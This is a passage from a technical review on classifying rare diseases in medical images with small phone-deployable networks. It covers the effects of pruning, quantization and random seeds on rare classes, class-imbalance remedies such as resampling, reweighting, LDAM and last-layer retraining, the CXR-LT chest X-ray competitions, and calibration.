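Transformers cut a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to each other. They have fewer built-in assumptions about images than convolutional networks and usually need more data. *Improving Diagnostic Sensitivity in Imbalanced Oral Cancer Image Classification* (Ormeño-Arriagada, Zúñiga and colleagues, 2026) compared one small convolutional network with two transformers on 3,000 phone photographs of mouths from Sri Lanka. The four classes were healthy, benign, potentially malignant and cancer, and cancer made up 4.3% of the images. All three networks started from ImageNet weights. The researchers divided the photographs into five parts and scored the networks on each part in turn after training on the other four. They repeated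 this with augmentation, adding randomly altered copies of images from the smaller classes.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy, untreated data | Cancer sensitivity, untreated data | Cancer sensitivity, augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 | 69.3% | 44.6% | 50.3% |
| Swin Transformer | 88 | 68.0% | 37.9% | 51.3% |
| Vision Transformer | 86 | 62.9% | 15.4% | 44.1% |

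Without augmentation, the small network found nearly three times as many cancers as the Vision Transformer. Augmentation removed most of that lead, and the Swin Transformer then found about as many cancers as the small network. Even with augmentation, the best network missed nearly half the cancers. Many of the missed cancers were labelled "potentially malignant", which should still lead to the patient seeing a doctor.

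Several features of the design make the ranking of the networks uncertain. EfficientNet-B0 received images of 480 by 480 pixels and the transformers received images of 224 by 224, so the small network had more than four times as many pixels per image. The dataset has no patient identifiers, so photographs of the same mouth may be in both the training and scoring sets. The scoring set was also used to choose which saved version of each network to report, which inflates all the results. The paper lists 129 cancer images in its description of the data but bases its sensitivities on 195, without explaining the difference.

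No comparison of augmented with untreated training was statistically significant after correction, and none could have been, because the smallest two-sided p-value a Wilcoxon signed-rank test can produce with five matched parts is 0.0625. For all three networks, cancer sensitivity rose with augmentation in every part where it changed, so the improvement is more credible than the lack of significance suggests.

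### Against medical foundation models

Foundation models are networks pretrained on data broad enough that they can be reused for many tasks. A model pretrained on a wide range of skin images might supply some of the variety that 73 dermatofibromas lack. *DermINO* (2025) reports that models pretrained on dermatology images consistently beat general-purpose ones at assessing malignant lesions, with PanDerm among the strongest. *SkinGPT-X* (2026) reports that, on 564 cases of eight rare skin diseases, a system of cooperating AI agents did better than a version of PanDerm adapted to the task.

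Other results show that large models can fail badly on rare classes. In tests reported in *Skin-R1* (2025), MedGemma-4B, a medical model with about four billion parameters, assigned 7,860 of 8,390 skin images to a single rare class of precancerous lesions. In *Mind the Rarities*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested large vision-language models on published case reports of rare skin conditions and found critical limitations in the models' reasoning. *TAP-Path* (2026) describes a compressed pathology foundation model that classified 90% of validation images correctly but had an average sensitivity of about 70% over the rare classes.

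These results do not show whether a foundation model would outperform a phone-sized convolutional network on a rare class. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies but excluded ordinary networks pretrained on ImageNet. Only 24.5% of the studies had confirmed validation on independent outside data, and only ten reported on calibration or uncertainty. A dermatology model probably has better features for an unusual lesion, but a developer who relies on that advantage still has to measure it on the rare class.

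### Removing and rounding weights

Developers often shrink a network further before putting it on a phone. Pruning sets some weights to zero, most simply those closest to zero already. Quantization keeps all the weights but stores each one with fewer bits. Woergaard and Selvan (2026), in *FairQuant*, use a common scheme that replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of a step $s$:

$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

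where $b$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a group is 0.5, eight bits give steps of about 0.004, and a weight of 0.03 becomes 0.0315. Four bits give steps of about 0.07, and the same weight becomes zero. Eight-bit storage cuts MobileNetV2 from about 14 megabytes to 3.5.

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, studied how such changes affect individual classes. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning, quantized trained networks in three ways, and checked which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes gained or lost accuracy relative to the average.

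| Version of ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Classes with a significant shift |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.68% | – |
| 30% of weights removed | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% removed | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% removed | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% removed | 72.60% | 637 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 |
| 8-bit weights, fixed-point arithmetic | 76.46% | 119 |

Each class had its own test at the 5% level, so about 50 of the 1,000 would show a shift by chance. The results for 16-bit storage and 30% pruning are therefore barely distinguishable from no effect. Removing half the weights lowered accuracy by less than one point but shifted 170 classes, and the losses were larger than the gains. Relative to the space saved, quantization affected classes more evenly than pruning did. Eight-bit storage reduces a network to a quarter of its size and shifted 119 classes, whereas removing 70% of the weights saves less space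 and shifted 372.

Hooker and colleagues also collected the images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned ones. These images were hard even for the unpruned networks, which classified 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all test images. People who reviewed a sample judged that 44% required distinguishing between closely similar categories, compared with 9% of other images. Telling an early melanoma from an atypical mole requires the same kind of distinction.

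ImageNet's classes contain similar numbers of images, so those results concern atypical images more than rare classes. *Prune Responsibly* (2020) reported that pruning also hurts underrepresented classes more than others. In *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested pruning in ResNet-50 on two chest X-ray collections, with 30 training runs for each. Mean average precision did not fall significantly until pruning reached 60% in one collection and 65% in the other. Rarer diseases tended to lose a fifth of their average precision at lower levels of pruning than common ones did. The rank correlations between a disease's frequency and the pruning level at which it lost that fifth were 0.61 and 0.93.

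*Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (Khalid, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to four pruning methods, two network designs and ISIC-2019, a collection of skin images whose rarest class, again dermatofibroma, has 203 training images. With every method, performance on rarer classes generally fell earlier and further. The researchers suspect that a network has many overlapping features for a common disease and few for a rare one, so removing weights is more likely to destroy something the rare class needs. Pruning also affected the heat maps that developers use to check which part of a picture influenced an answer. After the simplest method had removed 95% of the weights, the gradients used to compute those maps had almost vanished.

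Average precision probably exaggerates the link with frequency, because a network that guesses at random scores close to the finding's share of the test set. In one of Khalid and colleagues' test sets, that share is 38% for "no finding" and 0.3% for calcification of the aorta, so a network reduced to guessing loses a far larger proportion of its score on the rare finding. Holste and colleagues also didn't retrain their networks after pruning, as developers normally would to recover some of the loss. The direction of the effect seems well supported at heavy pruning, but its size in a moderately pruned and retrained phone network is uncertain.

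Quantization is the more common step for phones, but there is less medical evidence on it. Kanneti and Shah (2026), in *Quantized Machine Learning Models for Medical Imaging in Low-Resource Healthcare Settings*, stored a MobileNetV2 for brain scans in 16 bits, and accuracy went from 82.20% to 82.37%, a difference of one image in 573. They report a sixfold reduction in file size, but 16-bit storage only halves the size of the weights, so the original file probably also held values needed only for training. Woergaard and Selvan found that ResNet-18's accuracy on skin photographs was 50.6% without quantization, 50.5% with eight bits and 23.4% with four. They compared skin types and sexes but not diagnoses, and none of Kanneti and Shah's four classes was rare. Eight bits is therefore a reasonable default, but its effect on a rare class such as dermatofibroma has not been measured.

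### The same recipe, trained twice

Random numbers set the network's starting weights, the order of the training images, and how the images are flipped and cropped. Changing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, gives a different network from the same data and code.

Lockfisch and colleagues varied only the starting weights of the final layer between runs. On breast ultrasound, the accuracy of ResNet-50 differed by up to 16 percentage points. For half the ultrasound images, at least one of the 50 EfficientNet-B2 runs disagreed with the others. Picking the run with the best validation score did not help much, because validation scores were a poor guide to test scores. The small EfficientNet-B0 was less stable than B4 on ultrasound, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points compared with 1.4.

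Average accuracy can hide much larger changes in sensitivity for a rare class. A fifth of HAM10000 is about 2,003 images, of which 23 show dermatofibromas. If one run recognises 18 of them and another recognises 12, sensitivity falls from 78% to 52%, but accuracy changes by only 0.3 points, and correctly classifying six more moles would cancel that change. In the study of Xception on HAM10000, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.3 points over five runs, which is compatible with large changes in sensitivity for dermatofibroma.

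Measurements are consistent with this, though few of them isolate rare diagnoses. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) reports that, over three seeds, EfficientNetV2-S had a standard deviation of 0.7 points in accuracy and 1.1 in the F1 score averaged equally over classes. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), ten retinal networks that differed only in their seeds varied more on a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. Ten skin networks varied more within some skin types than overall. The small number of images could explain the extra spread for one skin type, but probably not for another.

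Differences between runs also weaken claims that one method beats another. If each method's score has a standard deviation $\delta$ across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\delta^2 + \delta^2} \approx 1.4\,\delta$$

before any uncertainty from the test set. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, simulated a $\delta$ of one percentage point. A one-point lead was then likely to be a false claim however large the test set, and a trustworthy lead had to exceed three points. For a class with 23 test images, $\delta$ could easily be several times as large. A single run that raises dermatofibroma sensitivity by ten points is therefore weak evidence for whatever the developer changed. Three seeds, the number in *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine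 Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), can expose an unstable class but measure its spread only roughly.

### The practical case for small networks

Small networks have advantages that do not depend on the overfitting argument. A phone can run one to classify a lesion without a connection and without sending the photograph anywhere, which protects the patient's privacy. Each use costs almost nothing. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* gives the example of a large language model that shrinks from 140 gigabytes to 35 with four-bit storage. The smaller version is still about 2,500 times the size of an uncompressed MobileNetV2.

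A model file on a phone stays the same until someone replaces it, whereas a company can change a model on its own servers without the clinic noticing. The developer can record which file went through testing and check that every phone has it.

Small networks are also easier to test because they need less computation. A developer can train one 20 times to see how much its melanoma sensitivity varies, which few could do with a model of several billion parameters. A phone can also run several small networks on each picture. Five copies of MobileNetV2 need about 1.5 billion operations per image, well under half of what one ResNet-50 needs. Lockfisch and colleagues found that combining networks, and passing a case to a human expert when they disagreed, improved both accuracy and stability. However, all the networks can make the same mistake, and extra computation doesn't increase the number of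 rare cases, such as dermatofibromas, in the test set.

The compressed network needs to be tested with the phone's own software and image resizing, because that is the version the phone runs. The developer can run the original and compressed networks on the same held-out images and count, for each diagnosis, how many correct answers became wrong and how many wrong answers became correct. In a test set with 223 melanomas, the compressed network might miss ten melanomas that the original caught and correctly classify ten moles that the original got wrong. Accuracy would stay the same, but the miss rate for melanoma would rise by 4.5 percentage points. Rounding during compression also shifts the scores, so a threshold chosen on the original network may flag fewer melanomas on the phone. If the developer retrains the network or compresses it differently, they have to repeat the counts for every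 class.

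## Training methods that favour rare classes

A network can do badly on dermatofibromas because its training data biased it towards predicting moles, or because 73 lesions show too little of what a dermatofibroma can look like. Almost every published remedy addresses the first problem. Developers change how often each class appears in training or how much each image counts in the loss, or they correct the network's scores afterwards. Most of these changes do not make the finished network larger, so they suit a phone classifier as well as a large one.

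### Changing how often the network sees each class

Oversampling shows the network rare images more often. A common procedure picks a class at random, with equal probability for each, and then picks an image from that class. An epoch of 10,015 draws from HAM10000 then contains about 1,431 images of each diagnosis. Each dermatofibroma image appears about 12 times per epoch, and each mole image about once every five epochs. A batch of 32 contains four or five dermatofibromas on average, whereas an ordinary batch usually contains none.

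The main worry is memorisation, since over 100 epochs the network trains on each of the 115 images more than 1,200 times. Zhou and colleagues list several resampling studies with accuracies above 99%, and report that accuracy fell by 5.2% to 8.7% on outside data, which they suspect is due to overfitting. Copying the rare images before dividing the data is a simpler mistake that would produce the same pattern, because copies of one photograph end up in both the training and test sets.

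Undersampling removes images from the larger classes until all classes match the smallest. For HAM10000, this leaves 805 images. Training is fast, but the developer discards 98% of the mole images and 90% of the melanoma images because the smallest class, a harmless growth, has so few.

There are milder versions. *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026), which describes the winning entry in the 2026 chest X-ray competition, repeats images of class $c$ by a factor of

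$$r(c) = \max\left(1, \sqrt{\frac{T}{f_c}}\right)$$

where $f_c$ is the share of images with the finding and $T$ is a threshold below which repetition starts. With $T$ at 10%, each dermatofibroma image would appear about three times per epoch. X-rays need this restraint because one image often shows several findings, so repeating it for a rare finding also repeats the common ones.

### Changing how much each image counts

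Weighting leaves the sampling alone and multiplies each image's loss by a number that depends on its class. Inverse-frequency weights are

$$w_c = \frac{N}{K\,n_c}$$

with $n_c$ images in class $c$, $K$ classes and $N$ images in all. In HAM10000, a dermatofibroma gets a weight of 12.4, a melanoma 1.3 and a mole 0.21. Every class then has the same total weight. In an untrained network, the upward and downward pushes on the dermatofibroma logit were 99 and 1,414 without weights, and with them both are about 1,226.

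Weighting has the same effect as oversampling when averaged over many batches. *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks* (Buda, Maki and Mazurowski, 2017) left weighting out of its experiments for this reason. The two methods differ in individual batches, however. With weighting, 69% of batches of 32 still contain no dermatofibroma, and when a batch contains one, that image carries about a third of the batch's total weight. If its label is wrong, the whole training step goes in a bad direction.

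Effective-number weights start from the idea that each new image of a class repeats some of what earlier ones showed. If the second image adds $\beta$ of a new example, the third $\beta^2$ and so on, then $n$ images are worth $(1-\beta^n)/(1-\beta)$ examples, and the weight is the inverse:

$$w_c \propto \left(\frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^{n_c}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The 2026 winners set $\beta$ to 0.9999 and used the exponent $\alpha$ to control the strength of the weighting. At that $\beta$, the 6,705 mole images count as 4,886 and the 115 dermatofibroma images as 114. With $\alpha$ at 1, the ratio between the two weights falls from 58 to about 43. With $\beta$ at 0.999, it would fall to 9.

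$\beta$ is largely a guess about how repetitive the images are, and the formula applies the same guess to every class. For dermatofibroma, it clearly overestimates the variety, since the 115 images show only 73 lesions.

Both kinds of weight depend on class size, not on the harm an error would cause. Inverse-frequency weights make a dermatofibroma count almost ten times as much as a melanoma. A developer can instead raise the melanoma weight by hand, which would make more sense for a phone classifier. Any such weights also shift the network's probabilities away from real frequencies, so the decision thresholds need to be reset after training.

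### Losses that depend on difficulty

Focal loss reduces the influence of images that the network already classifies well:

$$L = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Focal loss multiplies each image's usual loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p is the probability given to the correct class. With $\gamma$ at 2, an image with a $p$ of 0.9 keeps 1% of its usual loss and an image with a $p$ of 0.1 keeps 81%. The formula does not include class size. Scholz, Erdur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imbalance-aware loss functions improve medical image classification* that focal loss only deals with a side effect of imbalance, which is that rare classes tend to be harder to classify. Hard images from common classes, such as atypical moles, therefore gain influence too.

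Focal loss increases the relative influence of mislabelled images the most. The mislabelled mole in the earlier example contributes as much gradient as about ten well-recognised dermatofibromas under ordinary cross-entropy, and as much as about 370 under focal loss with a $\gamma$ of 2.

Developers can also build the loss from the score they care about. Scholz and colleagues replaced the counts in the F1 score with sums of predicted probabilities, which gives a smooth function that gradient descent can optimise. They did the same for the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score that uses all four cells of the two-by-two table. They tested these losses on brain scans from 1,174 patients with tumours and on 1,542 retinal photographs of healthy eyes, early glaucoma and advanced glaucoma.

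On the photographs, balanced accuracy, the average of the classes' sensitivities, was 69% with plain cross-entropy, 70% with focal loss and 75% with oversampling. Adding the F1 loss to cross-entropy and oversampling raised it to 77%. Most of the gain came from oversampling, and with a single training run on the photographs, the last two points could easily be chance. With the F1 loss alone, the network did not correctly identify any cases of early glaucoma, and with oversampling and the Matthews loss alone, it did not correctly identify any healthy eyes.

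X-ray classifiers usually give each finding a separate probability, because findings can occur together. If a finding is present in one image in 1,000, the other 999 push its logit down during training. Lai, Yao and colleagues (2023), who added 26 rare diseases to a public chest X-ray dataset, call this over-suppression and use a penalty to counteract it. The more widely used remedy is asymmetric loss, which applies focal loss with a larger exponent to images without the finding. One 2026 competition entry used an exponent of 6 for images without the finding and 1 for images with it. With an exponent of 6, once the predicted probability falls to 0.1, an image without the finding keeps a millionth of its loss. Images whose reports omit a finding that is present can still distort training, because the network may give them a high probability and their loss then stays large.

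### Margins and corrected priors

A margin loss makes the training task harder for rare classes. During training, the program subtracts a margin from the logit of the correct class, so the network has to beat the other classes by more than usual. In label-distribution-aware margin loss, or LDAM, the adjusted logit is

$$o_y' = o_y - \frac{C}{n_y^{1/4}}$$

where $C$ sets the overall size of the margins. For HAM10000, the dermatofibroma margin is 2.8 times the mole margin. Developers often combine LDAM with deferred re-weighting, which means training without class weights at first and switching them on for the later epochs. A network that has memorised 115 photographs can meet the margin on all of them and still fail on the next patient.

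Logit adjustment corrects the skewed prior directly. Buda and colleagues give the reasoning: a well-trained network's output approximates the probability of a class given the image, which includes the class's frequency in the training data, so dividing by that frequency takes it out. In terms of logits, with $\pi_j$ as the share of class $j$ in the training data, the correction is

$$o_j' = o_j - \log \pi_j$$

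A developer can apply logit adjustment to a trained network or build it into training. The second option adds $\log \pi_j$ to the logits in the loss, where $\pi_j$ is the proportion of training examples in class $j$, and leaves that term out when the network is used.

Adjusting for HAM10000's class shares changes the probabilities for the lesion in the softmax example from 0.21 to 0.16 for melanoma, from 0.69 to 0.09 for mole and from 0.10 to 0.76 for dermatofibroma. The prediction changes from mole to dermatofibroma, and the probability of melanoma falls. The adjusted probabilities would be right if the diagnoses were equally common, but they are not equally common in any clinic. Dividing a class's scores by a constant also doesn't change how those scores rank the images, so it cannot improve the AUC.

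### Retraining the last layer

Retraining the final layer on balanced data can both reveal a skewed prior and correct it. After ordinary training, the developer freezes everything below the final layer, resets that layer and trains it again with equal numbers of images from each class. In MobileNetV2 with seven diagnoses, that means retraining 8,967 of the 2.2 million parameters, which takes very little computing time.

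A method called τ-normalisation avoids the retraining. It divides each class's weight vector in the final layer by the vector's length raised to a power τ, since common classes tend to have longer weight vectors. Neither method can help if the frozen features do not respond to some form of the disease.

### The first systematic comparison

Buda and colleagues made balanced collections of everyday images imbalanced and compared seven remedies, mostly forms of sampling and prior correction. They trained 22,500 small networks on handwritten digits, 640 on CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes), and 15 copies of ResNet-10 on ImageNet. They started all the networks from random weights and judged them mainly by AUC averaged over the classes.

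Oversampling was the best method in almost every test on the digits and on CIFAR-10. It worked best when it removed the imbalance completely. The gap between training and test accuracy did not widen as training went on, so the researchers concluded that oversampling does not make convolutional networks overfit. Undersampling often did worse than no remedy. Imbalance did far more damage on the harder task, CIFAR-10, where a given ratio was about as harmful as a ratio 100 times as large on the digits.

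On ImageNet, however, the AUC was lower with oversampling. When 900 of the 1,000 classes had a hundredth as many images as the others, three runs without any remedy scored between 90.1% and 90.7%, and three with oversampling scored between 88.2% and 88.4%. Buda and colleagues advise caution because scores varied by more than four points between runs, but only the undersampling runs varied that much. Each rare class had about ten images, and repeating so few may well have led to the memorisation that the smaller tests did not show.

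The study provides little evidence about medical images. Its rare classes were random samples of ordinary ones, so their images did not come from unusual cameras or sites, and no variants were systematically missing. For CIFAR-10, the researchers also reported the best of eight runs, chosen by test score.

### A benchmark on chest X-rays

Holste, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran the first broad comparison of these methods on medical images in *Long-Tailed Classification of Thorax Diseases on Chest X-Ray*. They kept only single-label images from two public collections, leaving 88,637 from NIH ChestXRay14 and 111,792 from MIMIC-CXR, with imbalance ratios of 6,491 and 4,438. The smallest class had seven training images. They trained the same ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, with 15 variants of the loss or sampling and kept everything else fixed. The table shows accuracy on test sets with 30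 images per class. Rare classes had fewer than 100 training images and common classes had more than 1,000.

| Method | Rare, NIH | Rare, MIMIC | Common, NIH | Common, MIMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 1.7% | 2.2% | 41.9% | 50.3% |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 25.8% | 13.3% | 24.8% | 47.3% |
| Effective-number weights | 21.7% | 22.2% | 29.5% | 49.3% |
| Focal loss, no class weights | 4.2% | 2.2% | 36.2% | 47.7% |
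| LDAM, no class weights | 14.2% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 49.7% |
| LDAM, deferred effective-number weights | 25.0% | 35.6% | 47.6% | 52.0% |
| τ-normalisation | 8.3% | 6.7% | 45.7% | 52.0% |
| Last layer retrained | 30.0% | 36.7% | 43.3% | 49.0% |

Without a correction for class imbalance, the network almost never recognised a rare disease. Retraining the last layer raised the number of correct answers on MIMIC's rare classes from 2 to 33 out of 90. This suggests that the network had already learned useful features for many rare cases but that its final layer was not using them. Class weighting throughout training also helped, but in the NIH data it reduced performance on the common classes by 12 to 17 points. Retraining the last layer reduced it little or not at all.

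Training with some correction for class frequency outperforms training with none by a margin large enough to trust. The ranking among the better methods is much less certain. On MIMIC, last-layer retraining and LDAM with deferred weights differ by one image.

Much of the gain in balanced accuracy came with extra false alarms. On the larger test sets, which had natural class frequencies, retraining the last layer raised balanced accuracy from 11.5% to 29.4% in the NIH data and from 16.9% to 29.6% in MIMIC. The F1 score averaged equally over classes changed little, from 0.131 to 0.138 in the NIH data and from 0.183 to 0.170 in MIMIC. F1 falls when positive predictive value falls, so a clinic using the retrained network would find more rare disease but also have to check many more healthy patients.

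### The CXR-LT competitions

The three CXR-LT competitions tested whole systems, and each team could choose its own network and extra data. They scored entries by mean average precision, which gives every finding equal weight. For each finding, average precision summarises how many of the highest-scoring images have it. The findings and test images changed each time, so scores from different years are not comparable.

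| Year | Findings | Winning system | Score, all findings | Score, rare findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26 | one ConvNeXt-S, combining several views | 0.372 | 0.242 |
| 2024 | 40 | 12 ConvNeXt networks, synthetic images | 0.281 | 0.136 |
| 2026 | 30 | two ConvNeXtV2-Base networks | 0.585 | 0.468 |

In 2023 and 2024, "rare" means findings that make up under 1% of training images. In 2026, it means those between 0.1% and 1%, and findings below 0.1% form a separate group.

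*Towards long-tailed, multi-label disease classification from chest X-ray* (Holste, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes the nine leading entries of the 2023 competition. Only the top five weighted the loss by class, and their lead over the others was widest on uncommon findings. The organisers attribute this lead to the weighting. However, the seventh team used oversampling instead and scored 0.216 on rare findings, almost level with the fourth team's 0.220. The winner's clearest advantage was on fractures and nodules, probably because its network combined frontal and side views of the same patient.

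In 2024, the top four teams finished within 0.004 of one another. Lin and colleagues rescored them on the 26 findings from the year before, and all four scored between 0.370 and 0.373. The 2023 winner had scored 0.372 on a different split of the same images, so another year of work seems to have improved scores on those findings very little.

The 2026 winners scored 0.585 and the second team 0.483. Nearly all of the difference comes from six findings in the very rare group, on which the winners averaged 0.826 and the second team 0.328. On the other 24 findings, they averaged 0.53 and 0.52. For hydropneumothorax (air and fluid together around the lung), the winners scored 1.000 and the next-best team 0.167. A single positive test image would give those scores if the winners ranked it first and the other team ranked it sixth. The lead may reflect real skill on very rare findings, but a handful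 of X-rays could have produced it.

### Loss, pretraining or sheer size

The competition results cannot show which technique mattered, because each entry combined many. The 2026 winners used effective-number weights, a margin for positive labels and repeated sampling. They also started from a network pretrained on another hospital's X-rays and averaged the predictions of two networks over six altered versions of each image. They do not report results with any of these left out. Dong and colleagues warn that the leaderboard compares complete systems, and conclude that reweighting and resampling "remain insufficient" for rare findings.

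The CXR-LT 2026 winners' own paper shows that they used ordinary convolutional networks for the 30 findings with training labels. They used a foundation model trained on images and text only for a separate task, on diseases absent from those labels. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (Dong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier summary, suggested that the winners owed their lead to such a model.

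The second-placed team in 2026 lists no special loss for imbalance, yet it scored 0.455 on rare findings, close to the winners' 0.468. The fifth-placed team used LDAM and balanced sampling but pretrained only on everyday photographs, and it scored 0.368. This is weak evidence that X-ray pretraining mattered more than the choice of loss. As a counterexample, the fourth-placed team in 2023 used one network, pretrained only on ImageNet, and scored only 0.021 below the winner overall.

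Large ensembles seem to add little. The fourth-placed team in 2024 used a single ConvNeXt-S, with much the same design as the 2023 winner. It scored 0.277 overall and 0.125 on rare findings, while the 2024 winner's 12 networks scored 0.281 and 0.136.

A single ConvNeXt-S has about 50 million parameters and ConvNeXtV2-Base has about 89 million, so none of the three winning systems is small. Among the top entries, the fifth entry of 2023 came closest to using a small network, with ResNet-50 as its image network. It matched the winner's score of 0.243 on rare findings, but it also used a text model, extra X-ray collections and an ensemble.

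Dong and colleagues describe six systems, of which only one, a DenseNet-121, was clearly a small network. It did badly, scoring 0.157 on rare findings and 0.038 on very rare ones. Its size is only one possible reason. The team also used images of 224 by 224 pixels, while most others used 384 or more, and retrained only the later layers. In addition, a first network labelled some X-rays "normal" before the disease classifier saw them, so the classifier could not catch any sick patients wrongly labelled as healthy.

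For a phone classifier, the parts of the winning recipes worth copying first are balanced sampling, last-layer retraining, pretraining on other skin images, and higher resolution. The first three add no parameters or computation once training is over. Higher resolution adds computation but no parameters. Going from 224 to 512 pixels a side would take MobileNetV2 from 0.3 to about 1.6 billion operations per image, still well below ResNet-50 at 224 pixels.

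### Augmentation and synthetic images

Augmentation with flips, rotations, crops and brightness changes teaches the network that these changes do not affect the diagnosis, so it is useful only if that is true. Turning a photo of a mole upside down does not change the diagnosis, but mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, and a strong colour shift can turn a red vascular lesion brown.

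MixUp blends two images and their labels, and has worked well on everyday photographs. In the 2022 benchmark, its rare-class accuracy was 1.7% and 1.1%, no better than plain training. Holste and colleagues suspect that blending X-rays washes out the contrast that shows disease. SMOTE, an older method, creates new examples by interpolating between neighbouring examples of the same class. It was designed for tables of measurements, and Scholz and colleagues note that averaging pixels rarely gives a sensible picture.

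Generative models can produce much more convincing images. In a generative adversarial network, one network makes images while a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step, often guided by a written description. Either could in principle supply dermatofibromas that look different from the 73 in HAM10000, but only if the generator has learned those variants from other data. Training an adversarial network on the same 73 lesions may even narrow the range, because these networks are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces common lesion shapes and leaves out the rare ones, as Zhou and colleagues describe.

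A generator trained on a much larger collection of images is more promising. Those images might include scar-like centres in other conditions, or unusual dermatofibromas from a different hospital, which the generator could combine. But it might also produce combinations that no patient has, and the classifier would learn those too.

The competition results for synthetic images are mixed. In 2023, the sixth-placed team used a model called RoentGen to create extra X-rays of rare findings from written descriptions. The team scored 0.179 on those findings, eighth of the nine teams. The 2024 winners generated 100 images for each rare disease, using descriptions that listed several abnormalities, as real patients often have. They scored 0.136 on rare findings, the same as the third-placed team, which used a weighted loss and no synthetic images. The teams differed in so many other ways that neither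 result isolates the effect of the synthetic images.

A fair test of generated images would train the same small network several times with and without them, and score it only on real photographs from patients whose images were not used to train the generator. It should also include plain oversampling as a comparison, since 100 extra pictures of a rare disease raise its share of the training data even if they show nothing new. Dermatologists could check a sample for impossible lesions, though they would find it harder to notice which real variants are missing.

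### What only new cases can add

Sampling, weights, margins, corrected priors and last-layer retraining all change the emphasis on examples the developer already has. This can make a large difference, as the increase from 2 to 33 correct answers out of 90 shows, but it adds no new lesions. Suppose 1% of dermatofibromas have some unusual form. The chance that none of 73 lesions has it is 48%, whatever the class weights. With 300 lesions from different patients, the chance would be 5%.

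Training can gain new information without new patients. *GazeLT* (Bhattacharya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) guided training with eye-tracking data that showed where and when radiologists looked at chest X-rays. A "teacher" network learned to reproduce the radiologists' attention, and a second network learned from the teacher, so the finished classifier needs only the image. On the two datasets from the 2022 benchmark, it beat the best loss designed for imbalance by 4.1% in average accuracy. Part of that gain may come from the teacher's more elaborate design. Still, when a radiologist looks at a minor finding, the eye-tracking data show the network where in the picture to look, which a class weight cannot do.

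More cases are usually slow and expensive to collect, and they help most if they differ from the existing ones. Lesions from other clinics, cameras and skin types would help more than further photographs of the same 73 lesions, which would add little. The developer also has to choose which disease to collect more cases of. For the phone classifier, collecting several hundred early melanomas that look like moles would probably protect more patients than collecting the same number of dermatofibromas.

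## From scores to decisions

For each lesion, the phone classifier produces seven probabilities, which the app uses to decide whether to advise the patient to see a doctor. The simplest rule is to follow the most probable diagnosis. Under this rule, a lesion with a 21% probability of melanoma and a 69% probability of being a mole is treated as a mole, and the patient isn't told about the possible cancer. The alternative is an operating threshold, a score above which the app advises seeing a doctor even if another diagnosis is more probable. To choose a threshold, a developer has to know what the scores mean, and most training methods that favour rare classes change their meaning.

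### Calibration and its measures

A classifier is calibrated for melanoma if about 20% of the lesions it gives a 20% probability of melanoma are melanomas, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is separate from the ability to rank cases. A program that gives every HAM10000 image a 1.15% probability of dermatofibroma is perfectly calibrated for that class, but it cannot distinguish dermatofibromas from other lesions.

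The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

It combines calibration and ranking in one number. Expected calibration error measures calibration alone. It sorts the images into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction $\bar p_b$ in each bin with the observed frequency $\bar y_b$:

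$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar y_b - \bar p_b\right|$$

The usual version of calibration error uses only the highest class probability for each image, so a diagnosis that rarely ranks first hardly affects it. A class-wise version checks the probabilities of every class, but it still averages over all images, and most images do not show the rare disease.

Suppose a classifier gives 200 of 10,000 images a 50% probability of a rare cancer, and 50 of those 200 patients (25%) have it. It gives the other 9,800 images a probability of 0.5%, and 49 of those patients have the cancer, exactly as predicted. The high scores are twice as high as they should be, yet the expected calibration error is only 0.02 × 0.25, or 0.005, because the 9,800 low-scoring images dominate the average. The Brier score is 0.0099, the same as for a program that gives every image a probability of zero.

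The calibration intercept is more informative here. It is the constant that must be added to all the predicted log odds to make the average prediction match the observed frequency. A negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high. The calibration slope falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme. For a rare class, both depend on the few positive cases in the test set.

### Correcting for different class frequencies

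A calibrated score stops being calibrated when the disease becomes more or less common. By Bayes' rule, the odds of disease given a picture $x$ are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{P(x \mid \text{disease})}{P(x \mid \text{no disease})}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

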